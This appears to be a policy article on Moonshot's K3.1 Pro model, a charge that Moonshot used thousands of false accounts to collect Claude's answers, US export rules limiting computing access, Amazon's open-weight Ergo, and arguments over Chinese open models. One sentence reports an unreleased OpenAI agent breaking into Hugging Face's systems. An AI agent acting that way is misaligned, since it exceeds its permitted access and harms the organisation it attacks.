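Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation for the gain, because a model that learns from its own successful attempts doesn't need a teacher. Such a model can also surpass every model it might have copied, as K3.1 Pro did when Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0. That result is evidence that copying alone was not enough, but Moonshot could still have started from copied solutions and improved on them through reinforcement learning.

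K3.1 Pro therefore refutes the claim that a Chinese company could make no progress once American companies strengthened their defences, at least for the few months in question. No later model can disprove the February charge that Moonshot used thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers, because that charge concerns past conduct. Moonshot could answer it by letting an outside auditor examine its training data and records of where each dataset came from. The audit could also show how much K3.1 Pro improved by learning from its own attempts.

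### The November limits on computing access

The rule that took effect on 19 November is more likely to affect Moonshot than anything officials said in July. BIS said it issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The main provision, according to Morrison Foerster, requires companies to get a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country.

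The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each value. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A GB300 can perform about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which makes 60,000 units, so the threshold is 200 chips, or slightly less than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

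Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to serve its models efficiently, so a foreign data centre could still run Kimi for customers without exceeding the limit. Training a flagship model takes thousands of chips. Moonshot could not easily split a training run among several small sites, because the chips must constantly exchange data and the rule combines the capacity of data centres linked to work as a unit.

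Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Kratsios said Moonshot used its GB300s in Thailand.

EconoTimes wrote on 28 November that the limits could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 months or longer. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not arrive until 2027. Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. If the forecast is right, Moonshot's next major version would come in July 2027 or later instead of around January.

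The rule's effect on Moonshot depends largely on how much of the company's computing power is abroad, which it has not disclosed. If most of it is in China, the rule will change little. If a large part is in Southeast Asia, Moonshot will have to train models and serve customers with fewer chips. It already had to stop taking subscriptions in July because it had too few. Updates like K3.1 Pro may be affected less than new flagships, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which separate groups of chips can do with less communication than pretraining requires.

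Moonshot has worked with scarce computing power before. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum earlier in the year that the shortage "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". K3's design partly supports her claim. But efficiency only reduces the harm from a shortage, because a more efficient method also does more with more chips.

Politics could still change the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January. Its announcement, BIS (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a dispute between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over delays in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers and that the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Trump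 suggested Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang, who had argued in July for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

### Amazon's Ergo and the commercial response

American companies had been building on Kimi long before K3.1 Pro. Besides Cursor and Thinking Machines, Gordon mentions the delivery company DoorDash, whose chief technology officer said in July that it gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Officials were then discussing whether to encourage American open-weight models in order to make Chinese ones less attractive.

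Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and offered it as an American alternative. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If that is the cost per attempt, each solved task costs about an eighth as much with Ergo, provided a program can check the results. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

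Ergo is behind K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index too. Its advantage is its American origin, which matters to government contractors and to any company that fears a ban on Chinese models or a hidden fault in one. Amazon probably built it in response to Chinese open models in general, not K3.1 Pro, since building it would have taken more than five weeks.

### The case for restriction and the case for open models

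The case for restriction doesn't depend on the distillation charge. Nobody can recall published weights, and K3.1 Pro's results in the British hacking tests show that the risk is real. A foreign government has very little influence over Moonshot once the weights are out, but it can delay the training of the company's next model. Each month of delay gives defenders another month to use the best closed models to repair their software. On this argument, the November rule is a better instrument than sanctions over distillation, which would punish past conduct and leave the weights in circulation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubted in May that the government's plan against distillation would frighten Chinese developers.

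There is also an economic argument against distillation. Anthropic pays for the research behind Claude and has to recover the cost from customers. If a competitor can copy part of the result and sell it for less, Anthropic and others will have less reason to pay for the next advance. The argument is weaker if the copy is less complete, because the original developer loses less. In an April cable, the State Department told its diplomats that distilled models look comparable on "select benchmarks" but do not match the originals.

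*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that attackers and developers in other countries would keep using Chinese open models after an American ban, so American researchers and companies would lose a tool and gain no protection. According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American startups urged the government not to cut off their access to these models. Hugging Face also used one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to defend itself when an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July.

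Open weights also protect customers from losing access. In June, the American government abruptly forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for a time over security concerns. A company running Kimi on its own machines could have kept using it. Supporters also cite price, though they sometimes overstate the difference. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that most customers wouldn't pay "10 to 20 times more" for a slightly better model. By Gordon's prices, Fable cost just over three times as much as K3 per output token.

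These arguments mostly concern different decisions. The security argument supports limits on the chips used for training, while the argument for open models supports letting Americans use weights that are already public. A government could do both, which is close to what the Trump administration has done so far. But the two policies conflict over time, because if the chip limits work, American startups will have fewer strong Chinese models to download. The startups would then depend on Amazon and other American developers to publish models as good as Kimi.
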